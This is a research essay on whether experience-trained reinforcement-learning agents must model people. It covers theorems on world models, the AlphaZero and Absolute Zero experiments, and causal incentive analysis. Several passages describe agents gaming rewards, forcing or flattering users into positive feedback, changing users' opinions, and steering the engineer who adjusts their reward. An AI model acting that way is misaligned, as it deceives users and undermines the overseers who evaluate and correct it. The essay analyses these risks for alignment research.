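The safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to the essay in April 2025 with *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make them follow instructions or care about human welfare. He worries, among other things, that an agent could get a higher score by forcing a person to give positive feedback. A reader found this unrealistic and thought the agent would more likely learn some complicated stand-in for reward that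 led to alien behaviour in new situations. Byrnes answered that this was generalising from methods that don't work very well to future ones that will. If the reader is right, an agent with no model of people could still go badly wrong, because this kind of failure doesn't require outwitting anybody.

Another comment on Byrnes's post is more hopeful. The commenter leans towards thinking that developers will have to solve much of the problem of agents gaming their rewards anyway, because otherwise they won't get extreme capabilities. This is plausible for gaming that makes a product visibly worse, but less so for gaming that fools the people who evaluate the product, because they will mistake it for progress.

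Byrnes also rejects much of Shah's alternative. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that using AI to help supervise other AI is unlikely to work for the reinforcement learners he expects to follow language models. If he is right, the oversight that Shah hoped would make human models safe may be least reliable for the kind of agent Silver and Sutton want to build.

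## Have any systems been trained without human data, and are they free of people?

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, can play chess better than anyone alive without having any model of people. It is the clearest case of a very capable system that learned without human data. Developers have since described other systems in similar terms, but those systems learned much more from people.

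### AlphaZero

DeepMind's first champion Go program, AlphaGo, began by imitating human games. AlphaZero skipped this step. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain, it started with random weights and learned only by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability p for each move, along with an estimate v of the final result, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations, choosing moves for both sides. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. When the game ends, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce

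(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, π is the set of move probabilities that the search arrived at, and the last term discourages large weights. In other words, the network learns to predict who will win and to choose at a glance the moves it would have found by searching. The improved network then plays the next games.

Nothing in this formula refers to a person. After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program that relied on features designed by human experts. People gave AlphaZero the rules, a learning algorithm and its settings, and a way to represent the board as grids of numbers, based only on the rules.

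Even so, what AlphaZero learned predicts human play to some extent. Silver and colleagues looked at the twelve most popular human openings, each recorded more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero had discovered all twelve by itself and played them often, presumably because it was solving the same problem as people and some solutions work well for any player.

This kind of prediction should work best when people play well. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020) trained networks on the games of ordinary players. These networks predicted such players' moves better than Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. AlphaZero lacks knowledge of the mistakes people typically make, and an AI would need that knowledge to fool someone.

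AlphaZero's world was also very small. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls its achievement a form of general learning, "albeit limited to three games", and notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero shows that a system can become extremely skilled without human data when its world contains no people, but it can't show what such a system would learn in a setting full of people, such as a hospital.

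### AlphaProof

AlphaProof applies much the same method to mathematics. It writes proofs in the formal language Lean, which checks automatically whether they are correct, so no human has to judge them (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

AlphaProof still depended on people, although it generated a thousand proofs for every human one. Its language model was pretrained on human writing before it saw any formal proofs, and people also chose most of the problems it worked on. According to DeepMind's 2024 announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, another network translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into formal statements. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements, and could find proofs nobody had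 thought of.

The human proofs also reflected the habits of the people who wrote them. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, defines any number divided by zero as zero, because its contributors found this more convenient than handling an exception every time. They also name theorems by shared rules, so someone who knows what a theorem states can often guess its name. A program that learns to guess these names has learned to predict something about a community of mathematicians, though only how they label things.

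### A system that sets its own problems

A system can do without human questions by writing its own. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained a language model both to invent small programming puzzles and to solve them. In one type of puzzle, the model has to predict what a short program will output for a given input. In others, it has to work out the input from the output, or the program from examples of what it does. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer.

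The model earns a reward of 1 − s for inventing a puzzle, where s is the fraction of its attempts that solve the puzzle, but it earns nothing if every attempt fails. For example, a puzzle solved in one attempt out of four earns 0.75. This favours puzzles the model can solve only occasionally, so the puzzles get harder as the model improves. The researchers started the process with a single example, a program that returns its input.

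The "zero data" in the paper's full title refers only to the reinforcement learning stage. The researchers started with models from the Qwen and Llama families, which other developers had pretrained on huge amounts of human text and code. They also wrote the instructions for what sort of puzzles the model should invent.

While planning a puzzle in one run, a Llama-based version wrote that the aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment". The puzzles involved no humans, and the interpreter gave no reward for mentioning them, so the idea almost certainly came from pretraining. This shows that a model can keep what it knows about people while it trains on tasks that have nothing to do with them, though a single sentence isn't evidence of a plot.

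### What a puzzle reveals about its maker

If someone repeated this experiment with random weights and puzzles written by people, the agent would never see a human sentence, but the puzzles would still carry traces of their designers. Kumar and Garrabrant call these traces "Implicit Human Models" in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They expect the traces to be larger when designers have tuned an abstract puzzle to represent a problem that people care about.

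Sudoku is a simple example. The rules only restrict which digits may share a row, column or box. But people who publish sudokus make sure each has exactly one solution, and experienced solvers take advantage of this. If placing a digit would leave two interchangeable ways to finish the grid, they reject that digit, even though it breaks no rule. An agent rewarded for solving published puzzles quickly might learn the same trick. Researchers could test this by giving it grids with several solutions, where the trick would sometimes cause mistakes.

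An agent that had learned the trick would have only the crudest kind of human model, a general pattern in how people set sudokus. If a few setters with distinctive habits had written all the puzzles, the agent might also learn to recognise each one's style, which is a simple form of behaviour prediction. It is hard to see how the puzzles could teach it much more about people. Guessing what the author had in mind helps with a badly worded exam question, but not with a formal proof, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof of the statement as written.

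*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, shows that a robot can sometimes infer what people want from a single scene. In one example, a robot enters a room and sees an unbroken vase standing where people walk. It can infer that people probably don't want the vase broken, because otherwise somebody would have knocked it over by now.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the robot knows that someone has crossed the room ten times. A person who didn't care about the vase would break it on one crossing in five, while a person who cared would never break it. If the person didn't care, the chance that the vase would still be intact is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A robot that started with even odds should therefore conclude that the person cares with probability

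1 / (1 + 0.11) ≈ 90%.

Shah and colleagues applied this reasoning to whole histories with an algorithm they tested in small simulated worlds. For each set of preferences a person might have, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the action sequences that could have produced the present scene.

But the robot could draw this conclusion only because Shah and colleagues had given it a simple human model at the start, which included the fact that someone had been walking through the room and roughly how people with different preferences behave. The robot used the scene only to fill in the details. If nobody had been in the room, the intact vase would not have been evidence of anyone's wishes. AlphaZero started without a human model, and working out why people invented chess would not have helped it win.

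So an agent seems able to learn only aggregate patterns from traces of authorship, and perhaps to predict some behaviour, unless it already suspects that someone made its tasks. A far more capable agent might come to suspect this by itself, and no experiment has ruled that out. The safety risk would also depend on whose traces they are. Knowing the habits of sudoku setters is harmless, but knowing those of the engineers who write an agent's training problems might not be, because they may also inspect its work.

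### Why most agents start with a language model

Almost all of today's general-purpose agents, like Absolute Zero, start from a model pretrained on human text. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, credits reinforcement learning with making language-model agents superhuman at tasks where trial and error takes few resources, such as games, mathematics and coding. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's report that a model developed advanced problem-solving strategies when simply given the right incentives, but that model had also been pretrained on human text.

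There is a practical reason for this. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, each with ten options, and only one sequence earns the reward. An agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it will almost certainly never receive a reward. A pretrained model has a rough idea of what to do and will succeed often enough to improve. AlphaZero could learn without pretraining because it played against itself. Even when both sides play terribly, one of them sometimes wins, and the opponent is always as skilled as AlphaZero is.

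Self-play alone may not be enough in more complicated worlds. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, also learned by playing against versions of itself. But Vinyals and colleagues first trained it to imitate recorded human games, and kept using this data during reinforcement learning to help it explore useful strategies (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

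An agent that starts with a language model already has a model of humans, so experience can only change that model. A coding agent might learn through trial and error that its users rarely read long explanations, but it had already learned from pretraining that people get bored. Researchers can compare such an agent before and after reinforcement learning to see what experience added, but they need an agent trained from scratch to see what experience teaches by itself.

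### Who plans to start from scratch?

The most explicit plan comes from David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, with no pretraining, imitation or human data. They are partners at Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company, so they have an interest in promoting the plan. They cite AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, as evidence. When DeepMind stopped training on human games and relied on self-play, playing strength rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000 on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players.

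AlphaStar is a less encouraging precedent, and Kahn reports that three of the six "cofounders" who joined Silver at Ineffable in 2026 had worked on it with him. The company confirmed the appointments but declined to comment further, so outsiders can't yet tell how strictly it will exclude human data.

In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver said he would put agents in simulations, where they could learn to pursue goals and work together. He wouldn't say much about the simulations, but he suggested they would help with safety because researchers could watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. One of his investors, Ravi Mhatre, argued that the approach might produce better-aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. Mhatre's argument resembles Kumar and Garrabrant's hope, but Silver also wants superintelligence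 to discover new forms of government and economics. An agent could hardly design a government for people without learning about them at some point.

How much such an agent learns about people before it meets any will depend on how its creators build the simulations. Yang proposes training agents mostly inside a world model learned from real data, because real robots and laboratory experiments are slow and expensive. Her world model predicts the result of an action, the reward that will follow and the tasks an agent is likely to face, and all three predictions could contain information about people. Some existing world models simulate social behaviour, and some rely on a pretrained vision-language model to judge success. Some researchers have also drawn tasks from logs of people using computers. An agent could start training in such a simulation with random weights and still learn to predict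 the people recorded in the data used to build it.

Sutton and his cofounder Khurram Javed want Oak Lab's agents to learn from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep correcting what it has learned. In a post quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Sutton wrote that intelligence is "created and maintained from run-time experience". *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of his 2025 talk, describes an agent that learns continually in every component, plans with a world model and creates its own abstractions.

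If Sutton's approach works, an Oak agent deployed in an office would start out knowing nothing about people, unlike an agent trained in a simulation built from human recordings. Anything it learned about its colleagues would come from working with them.

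## Must a competent agent model everything around it?

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Cybernetics is the study of control in machines and living things, and a regulator is anything that keeps something else under control, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. If the title is right, a linen robot that reliably gets past the hospital's cleaner must be a model of her, whatever its engineers intended. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports that other researchers have cited the paper more than 1,700 times and that people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

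### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose the cleaner stands on the left of the corridor, and the robot sometimes passes her on one side and sometimes the other. If the choice affects the outcome, the robot could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the same side. If it doesn't, varying the choice only makes the robot more complicated. The most successful and simplest regulator therefore always responds to the same situation in the same way.

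Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model of the system. But the rule could assign the same action to every situation, as Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025). A robot that never leaves its charging bay follows such a rule, and the outcome is perfectly predictable because the linen never arrives. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called Conant and Ashby's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he had ever seen in mathematics. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports similar complaints about their paper's loose definitions of "model" and "goodness".

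The theorem also covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement that covers all good regulators. Whenever an agent keeps its situation within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment that it updates as signals come in. However, these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the agent. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why many simple machines do their jobs with no apparent model. Keeping one thing under control is too easy a task to force an agent to model people. For example, if the linen robot avoids the cleaner by stopping for any obstacle, an observer could attribute to it just the belief that something is in the way.

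### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues get a stronger result by considering agents that can pursue many goals. They were responding partly to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently just by reacting to it.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with some probability P. These probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of reasonably accurate estimates of these probabilities.

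Each of the agent's goals is a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is called the depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and alert them. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.04, this robot must succeed at least 76.8% of the time. The same limit applies to every goal up to depth n.

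The robot's choice between repairing the machine and looking for the engineer suggests which it treats as more likely to work. The proof uses such choices to estimate probabilities. Suppose the linen robot can sound a chime when the cleaner blocks its way, and she steps aside 70% of the time. An experimenter gives the robot the goal of chiming at her ten times, and its first move must commit it to one of two results, either that she steps aside at most r times or that she steps aside more than r times. When r is 6, "more than 6" comes true about 65% of the time. When r is 7, "at most 7" comes true about 62% of the time. A robot that always picks the more likely result will therefore switch from "more than r" to "at most r" as r goes from 6 to 7. From that switch, the experimenter can infer that the probability is about 0.7 without looking inside the robot or meeting the cleaner.

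Ten chimes give only a rough estimate, and an imperfect robot might switch in slightly the wrong place. If P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

When the probability P is 0.5 and the failure rate δ is 0.04, the error is at most about 0.10 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 51, and about 0.05 at depth 201. Halving the error takes about four times the depth. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it does so on goals of depth 2,001, its choices still determine P to within 0.05.

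One objection to the theorem is that it assumes most of what it proves, since a robot that does well at goals about how often the cleaner will step aside can obviously predict how often she will do so. This objection has some force, but the theorem applies however the agent learned. Even if engineers trained a policy by model-free reinforcement learning, with no component for predicting anything, someone could still extract the information from it. Richens and colleagues also need only a small set of simple goals for each probability, and they expect that many other sets of tasks would work too.

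They tested their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce agents that could handle deeper goals, and then extracted a world model from each agent's choices. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about failure rates.

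*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) helps explain this result. Nayebi proves a version of the theorem that limits only the agent's average regret, which is its average shortfall from the best possible performance across all the test goals. One part of the error in the agent's model shrinks as the goals get deeper, and another grows with the average regret. An agent can therefore fail at some goals and still have a good model, which makes the theorem much more relevant to real systems.

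### Agents with only immediate goals

The error bound is useless when n is 1, because it then divides by zero. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent doesn't need a world model to be perfect at goals it must reach in the very next step, and that no procedure can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy.

An agent with immediate goals only has to know which action works best. If a robot delivering linen needs a cleaner to move out of its way at the next step, it has to know that chiming works better than waiting. It would chime whether this worked 90% of the time or 30%, as long as waiting worked less often. The success rate matters when the robot plans a whole morning's deliveries, because it might have to choose between chiming several times and taking a long detour.

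But the robot's preference for chiming over waiting still contains information that helps predict what the cleaner will do, so the robot has a small implicit human model under the broad definition. The result on immediate goals is therefore weaker evidence for short-horizon training as a safeguard than it first seems. It also doesn't apply to the agents Silver and Sutton want to build, which would pursue goals over months or years.

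### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Randomness makes it harder to infer an agent's model of its environment from its choices. An agent that flips a coin between two alternatives succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its choices reveal nothing about the environment. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below one half, and the guaranteed accuracy is lower than for an agent that doesn't randomise. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and goals of depth 101, the error bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.07. An agent can't avoid learning about its environment just by acting at random, but a rougher model may be enough.

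The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to what happens, whether or not the agent can see it, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. After the first choice, moving at random is the best strategy for the goals in the proof, and the agent only needs to know which alternative has better odds.

Cifuentes gives two reasons why the theorem might not show that agents must learn about minds, even though a person's beliefs and intentions are hidden states of the environment. An agent would not need to know the hidden states if its goals referred only to its own observations, and the result might fail if the agent lost something by taking longer. Both conditions usually hold for agents that learn around people. A hospital can reward a robot for changing what the cleaner believes only if she says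 or does something that a sensor can record. Reinforcement learning agents also maximise a long-run total that gives less weight to later rewards, so they lose something by taking longer.

### Where the theorems stop applying to people

One difficulty with applying the other theorems to environments that contain people is that they cover agents with a wide range of goals, and the linen robot has one job. It could be excellent at delivering linen and very bad at goals about how often the cleaner steps aside without contradicting any theorem. Nayebi makes the general point that competence can't force an agent to distinguish between states if none of its goals depend on the difference. The health assistant is closer to the kind of agent Richens and colleagues have in mind, because its users can set it many different goals, most of which depend on what those users do.

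Even a general agent doesn't have to learn about rare events. Suppose that on one in every hundred deliveries, the cleaner steps out of a side room without looking. With δ = 0.04 and goals of depth 51, the error in this probability can be as large as 0.02. The robot could act as though she never does this, or does it three times as often as she really does. This is worrying because the rare things people do around machines are often what gets them hurt.

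A bigger difficulty is that people learn. In its first week, the robot might find that the cleaner steps aside for nine out of ten chimes. Once she notices that it always stops for her, she may step aside for only half of them. The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires this probability to stay the same. The theorem might still apply if the state included what she has learned about the robot, since a cleaner who trusts the robot to stop may have quite stable habits. But the robot can't observe that part of the state, because it is in her mind.

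Returning to an earlier state also becomes much harder. The proof relies on repeating the same action many times from the same starting point, but the cleaner can't forget the first nine chimes before she hears the tenth. If the robot runs over her foot once, it may never again be able to observe how she behaves without that memory.

This theorem doesn't establish what a competent agent must know about people who adapt, but that doesn't mean the agent can ignore them. An agent probably needs to know more about people whose habits change, because last month's averages will mislead it. Richens and colleagues expect the constraints on agents to be stronger in realistic environments, and think agents will need to do some learning on the job where they can't learn a good model in advance.

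The theorems also leave out some kinds of knowledge about causes. Suppose the cleaner walks faster on mornings when her trolley is full. To plan its deliveries, the robot needs to know that the two go together, but not whether she hurries because she has a lot to do or fills the trolley because she is in a hurry. Richens and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent must learn such causal relations to perform well after its environment changes in many different ways. Silver and Sutton want agents that can cope with a pandemic or a broken machine, so these agents may need this causal knowledge.

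Nayebi shows that even perfect performance on the test goals need not reveal what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose a robot meets one of two cleaners, each of whom steps aside half the time, whether or not it chimes. One ignores the chime, while the other always responds to it by doing the opposite of what she would have done in silence. The robot faces the same odds with both, so it can choose equally well without knowing which one it has met.

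### When an agent must remember what someone intends

A robot often has to act on something it can no longer see. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which an agent must keep such information in memory. Suppose an agent could be in either of two hidden situations that look exactly the same to it at some point, but the right action in one is wrong in the other. An agent that does well in both must remember something different in each.

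A person's intention can be the hidden situation. Suppose that each morning the cleaner intends to mop either the left or the right side of the corridor. When the robot reaches her, she is wringing out her mop in the middle, so the camera image is the same whichever side she intends to mop. The robot should pass on the side she isn't about to mop.

How strongly this forces the robot to remember depends on three numbers. Suppose that any robot that performs well enough meets her at this point with probability at least 0.8, that discounting reduces the value of what happens there to 0.9 of its full amount, and that passing on the wrong side costs 10. A robot that always chose the wrong side on one kind of morning would lose at least

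0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2

on mornings of that kind, compared with the best possible robot. If it chose wrongly half the time, it would lose at least 3.6.

If a robot's memory is the same on both kinds of morning, it must pass on the left equally often on both. If it is wrong 30% of the time when she means to mop the left side, it will be wrong 70% of the time when she means to mop the right. So it must be wrong at least half the time on one kind of morning, and its loss there must be at least 3.6. A robot whose loss is below 3.6 on both kinds of morning must therefore have a memory that differs between them.

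The same reasoning shows by how much. A robot that loses at most 1 can choose the wrong side at most 1/7.2, or about 14%, of the time. It therefore passes on the right at least 86% of the time on one kind of morning and at most 14% of the time on the other. Only its memory could produce this difference, so the two distributions of memory states must differ by at least 0.72, on a scale where 0 means that they are identical and 1 means that they don't overlap at all. (Both results assume that robots with losses of this size still meet her at that point with probability at least 0.8.)

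The theorem compares the robot's loss with that of a robot suited to her actual intention, so it doesn't guarantee that doing well is possible. If nothing she does before they meet shows which side she will mop, every robot has to guess, and its memory needn't hold anything about her intention because it has seen no evidence of it. The theorem applies only where people's earlier actions reveal their intentions, for instance when they put a wet-floor sign on the side they are about to mop.

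A safe alternative also weakens the pressure to model people. Suppose the robot can wait until she starts mopping, with a penalty of only 1. The best action is then better than the next best by 1 instead of 10, so the theorem forces separation only when the loss is below 0.36. A robot that always waits loses about 0.72 and doesn't need to know what she intends. Whether a robot must model intentions therefore depends partly on how heavily its designers penalize waiting.

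Yamin and colleagues tested the theorem in a small simulated maze where a corridor ends in a fork. In half of the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent isn't told. An agent with no memory reached the correct end only 19% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because it often ran out of time at the fork. Agents with some form of memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of episodes, and a simple agent that was told about the controls always succeeded.

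The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from a network's internal activity. When the agents first reached the fork, the probe's accuracy was at chance because nothing had yet revealed whether the controls were swapped. After the agents with memory had tried one branch and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time. For the agent without memory, it stayed at chance. This is good evidence for the theorem in a case built to satisfy its assumptions, but swapped controls are much simpler than a person's plans because they stay the same for a whole episode and one wrong turn reveals them completely.

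### What an agent can leave out

Even when an agent has to remember something about a person, it can usually ignore much else. In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues proposed the value equivalence principle, under which a model only has to produce correct value calculations for the policies and value functions that matter to the agent. The model can omit anything that makes no difference to those calculations.

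Yamin and colleagues use a related idea, which they call control equivalence. Two hidden situations are equivalent if the same actions are close to best in both, for every goal the agent might have. Suppose the cleaner is cheerful on some mornings and miserable on others, but mops the same way regardless. If the robot's only goals concern linen, her mood doesn't affect what it should do, and a perfect robot could be unaware of it.

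This is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which a capable agent must learn every common transition. Their theorem covers goals that can test any transition in the environment, so almost nothing is irrelevant. An agent with narrower goals can leave out more. If the hospital adds a reward for leaving staff in a good mood, the cleaner's mood becomes relevant, although the corridor and the people in it haven't changed. What an agent must learn about people therefore depends at least as much on what its designers reward as on how many people it meets.

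### Which human models competence can force

The theorems can most easily show that an agent needs the two simplest of the four grades of human model. If an agent has long-term goals that depend on when a corridor fills with people, it must learn that pattern to some degree of accuracy. If its success depends on how a particular person responds to it, and that person's habits are fairly stable, it must learn to predict their behaviour. A general assistant that works with people every day will usually meet both conditions, while a robot with one narrow job may meet neither.

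It is less clear whether a competent agent must attribute mental states to people. A robot that passes a cleaner on the correct side must remember something that correlates with her intention, but the position of the wet-floor sign would be enough, and the robot could remember that without representing her as intending anything.

However, the theorem of Yamin and colleagues can require something closer to mind reading. In a variant of the trolley test, the porter moves the cleaner's trolley while she is in the side room. On some mornings she sees this through the open door, and on others she has her back turned. When she comes out, the corridor looks the same to the robot either way, but she will walk to the far end if she saw the trolley move and to the lift if she didn't. If the robot has to choose a route that keeps out of her way, and no single route works for both cases, it can do well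 only by remembering whether she could see the trolley. A simple attribution of belief would contain the same information. As with the chimpanzees, though, the robot could still have learned only a rule about lines of sight.

These results concern the information in an agent's policy or memory, so a table of probabilities would satisfy them as well as a detailed simulation of a person. A table that covered everything a person might do would be impossibly large, so an agent with very broad goals would need a more compact way to predict people. It might reason about what they want and believe, as people do, or it might find some other method. That depends on how the agent learns, which, by design, the theorems do not specify.

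## Which rewards pass through people?

Silver and Sutton list 23 quantities that could serve as grounded rewards. Nearly half of them measure people in one way or another.

| What the number measures | Signals | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantities | climate metrics, power, distance, speed, energy consumption | 5 |
| People's choices | profit, sales, visits, stocks, likes, income, economic indicators | 7 |
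| People's bodies and minds | hunger, health metrics, exam results, pleasure/pain | 4 |
| Depends on the job | cost, error rates, productivity, success, yields, accuracy, efficiency | 7 |

This sorting takes some judgement. Cost could reasonably go in the second row, since people set prices. The words in the last row mean different things in different jobs. Accuracy depends on people's behaviour when the job is forecasting an election but not when it is forecasting rainfall, and "yields" could refer to wheat or to bonds. The number of signals that depend on people therefore varies with the job, from 11 to 18.

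Even the physical signals can depend on people. An office uses more energy when its staff prop a door open, and "distance" might mean how far a user has walked. Whether an agent has to learn about people to increase a signal therefore depends on what happens between the agent's action and the reward, not on the signal's name.

### Paths from action to reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse this with causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. One of their examples is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks:

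posts → user's opinions → clicks

There is also an arrow straight from posts to clicks, because some posts are more interesting than others.

An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on something if influencing it is a means of getting reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that this incentive can exist only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to the reward. The user's opinions lie on such a path, so the system may have a reason to change them.

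Some invented numbers show what the definition tests. Suppose a calm user clicks on 25% of apolitical posts and 20% of political ones. Political posts make the user angry, and an angry user clicks on 30% of them. The system therefore does best by showing political posts. Now imagine that it shows the same political posts, but the user keeps the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. Clicks fall to 20%. In symbols, there is an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative action d gives

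E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the reward and X_d is the value X would have taken if the agent had done d. Here the two sides are 20% and 30%. If the posts had no effect on opinions, the system would have shown the apolitical ones.

An agent can also have a reason to predict people it can't influence. In another of the paper's examples, an invented university uses a model to predict applicants' grades and rewards it for accuracy. The model's predictions don't change how well students do, so it has no incentive to control them, but it still benefits from information about them. In this example, race affects which high school a student attended, and the school affects the student's education. A model that sees the school gains nothing from also knowing the student's race, but if the designers hide the school, knowing the student's race improves its predictions.

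So an agent has a reason to influence people only if they lie on a path from its action to its reward, but it may have a reason to predict anyone who affects the reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee a reason to influence someone, and the diagrams can't show how strong either reason is. Designers must also know which arrows belong in the diagram, and Everitt and colleagues note that such diagrams can't easily represent causal relationships that change over time, as they do when people get used to a machine. An agent with no incentive to influence people might still change their opinions as a side effect.

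### An alloy, a cake and a month's sales

Three of the rewards that Silver and Sutton mention have quite different diagrams:

alloy recipe → simulated alloy → tensile strength

cake recipe → cake → user's enjoyment → user's report

special offer → customers' decisions → monthly sales

A simulator for designing alloys contains no people, so an agent could get extremely good at the task without any reason to predict or influence anyone. It might exploit mistakes in the simulator, but it wouldn't need to know who made them.

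A cake assistant has to learn what its user likes, which means predicting one person's behaviour. Suggesting a better cake may be the best way to get a good report from the user. But the report can differ from how much the user enjoyed the cake, so the assistant could also get a better report by saying that the recipe was a family favourite, or by seeming hurt after criticism. An assistant that could send only recipes would have fewer ways to influence the report than one that could chat.

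A reward based on monthly sales depends on thousands of people, but the agent may not need to know much about any of them. It could learn an aggregate pattern, such as that offers work better just after payday. If a few large customers accounted for most of the sales, however, the agent would gain from learning how each of their buyers negotiates.

All three are grounded rewards, because each measures a consequence of what the agent did, and the cake is Silver and Sutton's own example. Replacing human prejudgement with a grounded reward therefore doesn't always remove people from the path. Measuring an alloy's tensile strength instead of asking for an expert's opinion does remove a person, but using the eater's report on a recipe instead of a chef's opinion replaces one person with another.

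### User satisfaction as the top-level goal

An agent rewarded by only one of the 23 signals would not be a very general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a scheme in which the reward depends on what the user wants. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a single reward. If the user later reported being dissatisfied, that feedback would be used to adjust the network.

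They describe the scheme in words and call it "bi-level optimisation". In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of signals from the environment:

r_w = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is a signal and each w is its weight. At the lower level, the agent learns the policy π_w that earns the most of this reward over time. At the upper level, the system looks for the weights that lead to the best user feedback, F:

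choose w to maximise E[F | π_w], where π_w maximises E[Σ γᵗ r_w(t)]

Suppose the health assistant starts with a weight of 0.8 on steps and 0.2 on sleep, each scored out of 10. Long evening walks would score 9 for steps and 4 for sleep, while shorter lunchtime walks would score 6 and 8. The evening walks earn 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.0 and the lunchtime walks earn 6.4, so the assistant recommends evening walks. After two weeks, the user tells it they are exhausted. The system changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6. Evening walks now earn 6.0 and lunchtime walks 7.2, so the assistant recommends lunchtime walks instead, and the user is happier.

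The weights on steps and sleep last only as long as the user is satisfied with the results, so satisfaction is the real goal and the physical signals are a means to it. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote that one may view human feedback as the "singular reward function" behind the scheme. The scheme is attractive because a few reports from the user can direct a great deal of learning from sensors.

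But the scheme also lets a person influence the reward from every signal in the table, including the physical ones. If an engineer's satisfaction tunes the reward of an agent that designs alloys, the agent's work affects the engineer's opinion, which affects the weights and therefore the agent's later rewards. An agent that plans far enough ahead could gain by steering the engineer towards weights that are easy to score well on. If it instead judged its plans only by today's weights, it would have a reason to keep the engineer content so that nobody changes them. These reasons disappear if the agent's planning stops before the next adjustment, but Silver and Sutton want agents that plan over months or years.

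The upper level could favour flattery even if the agent never plans any. If one set of weights happens to produce an assistant that leaves people pleased but no fitter, it will get good feedback and the system will keep those weights.

### Byrnes's objections

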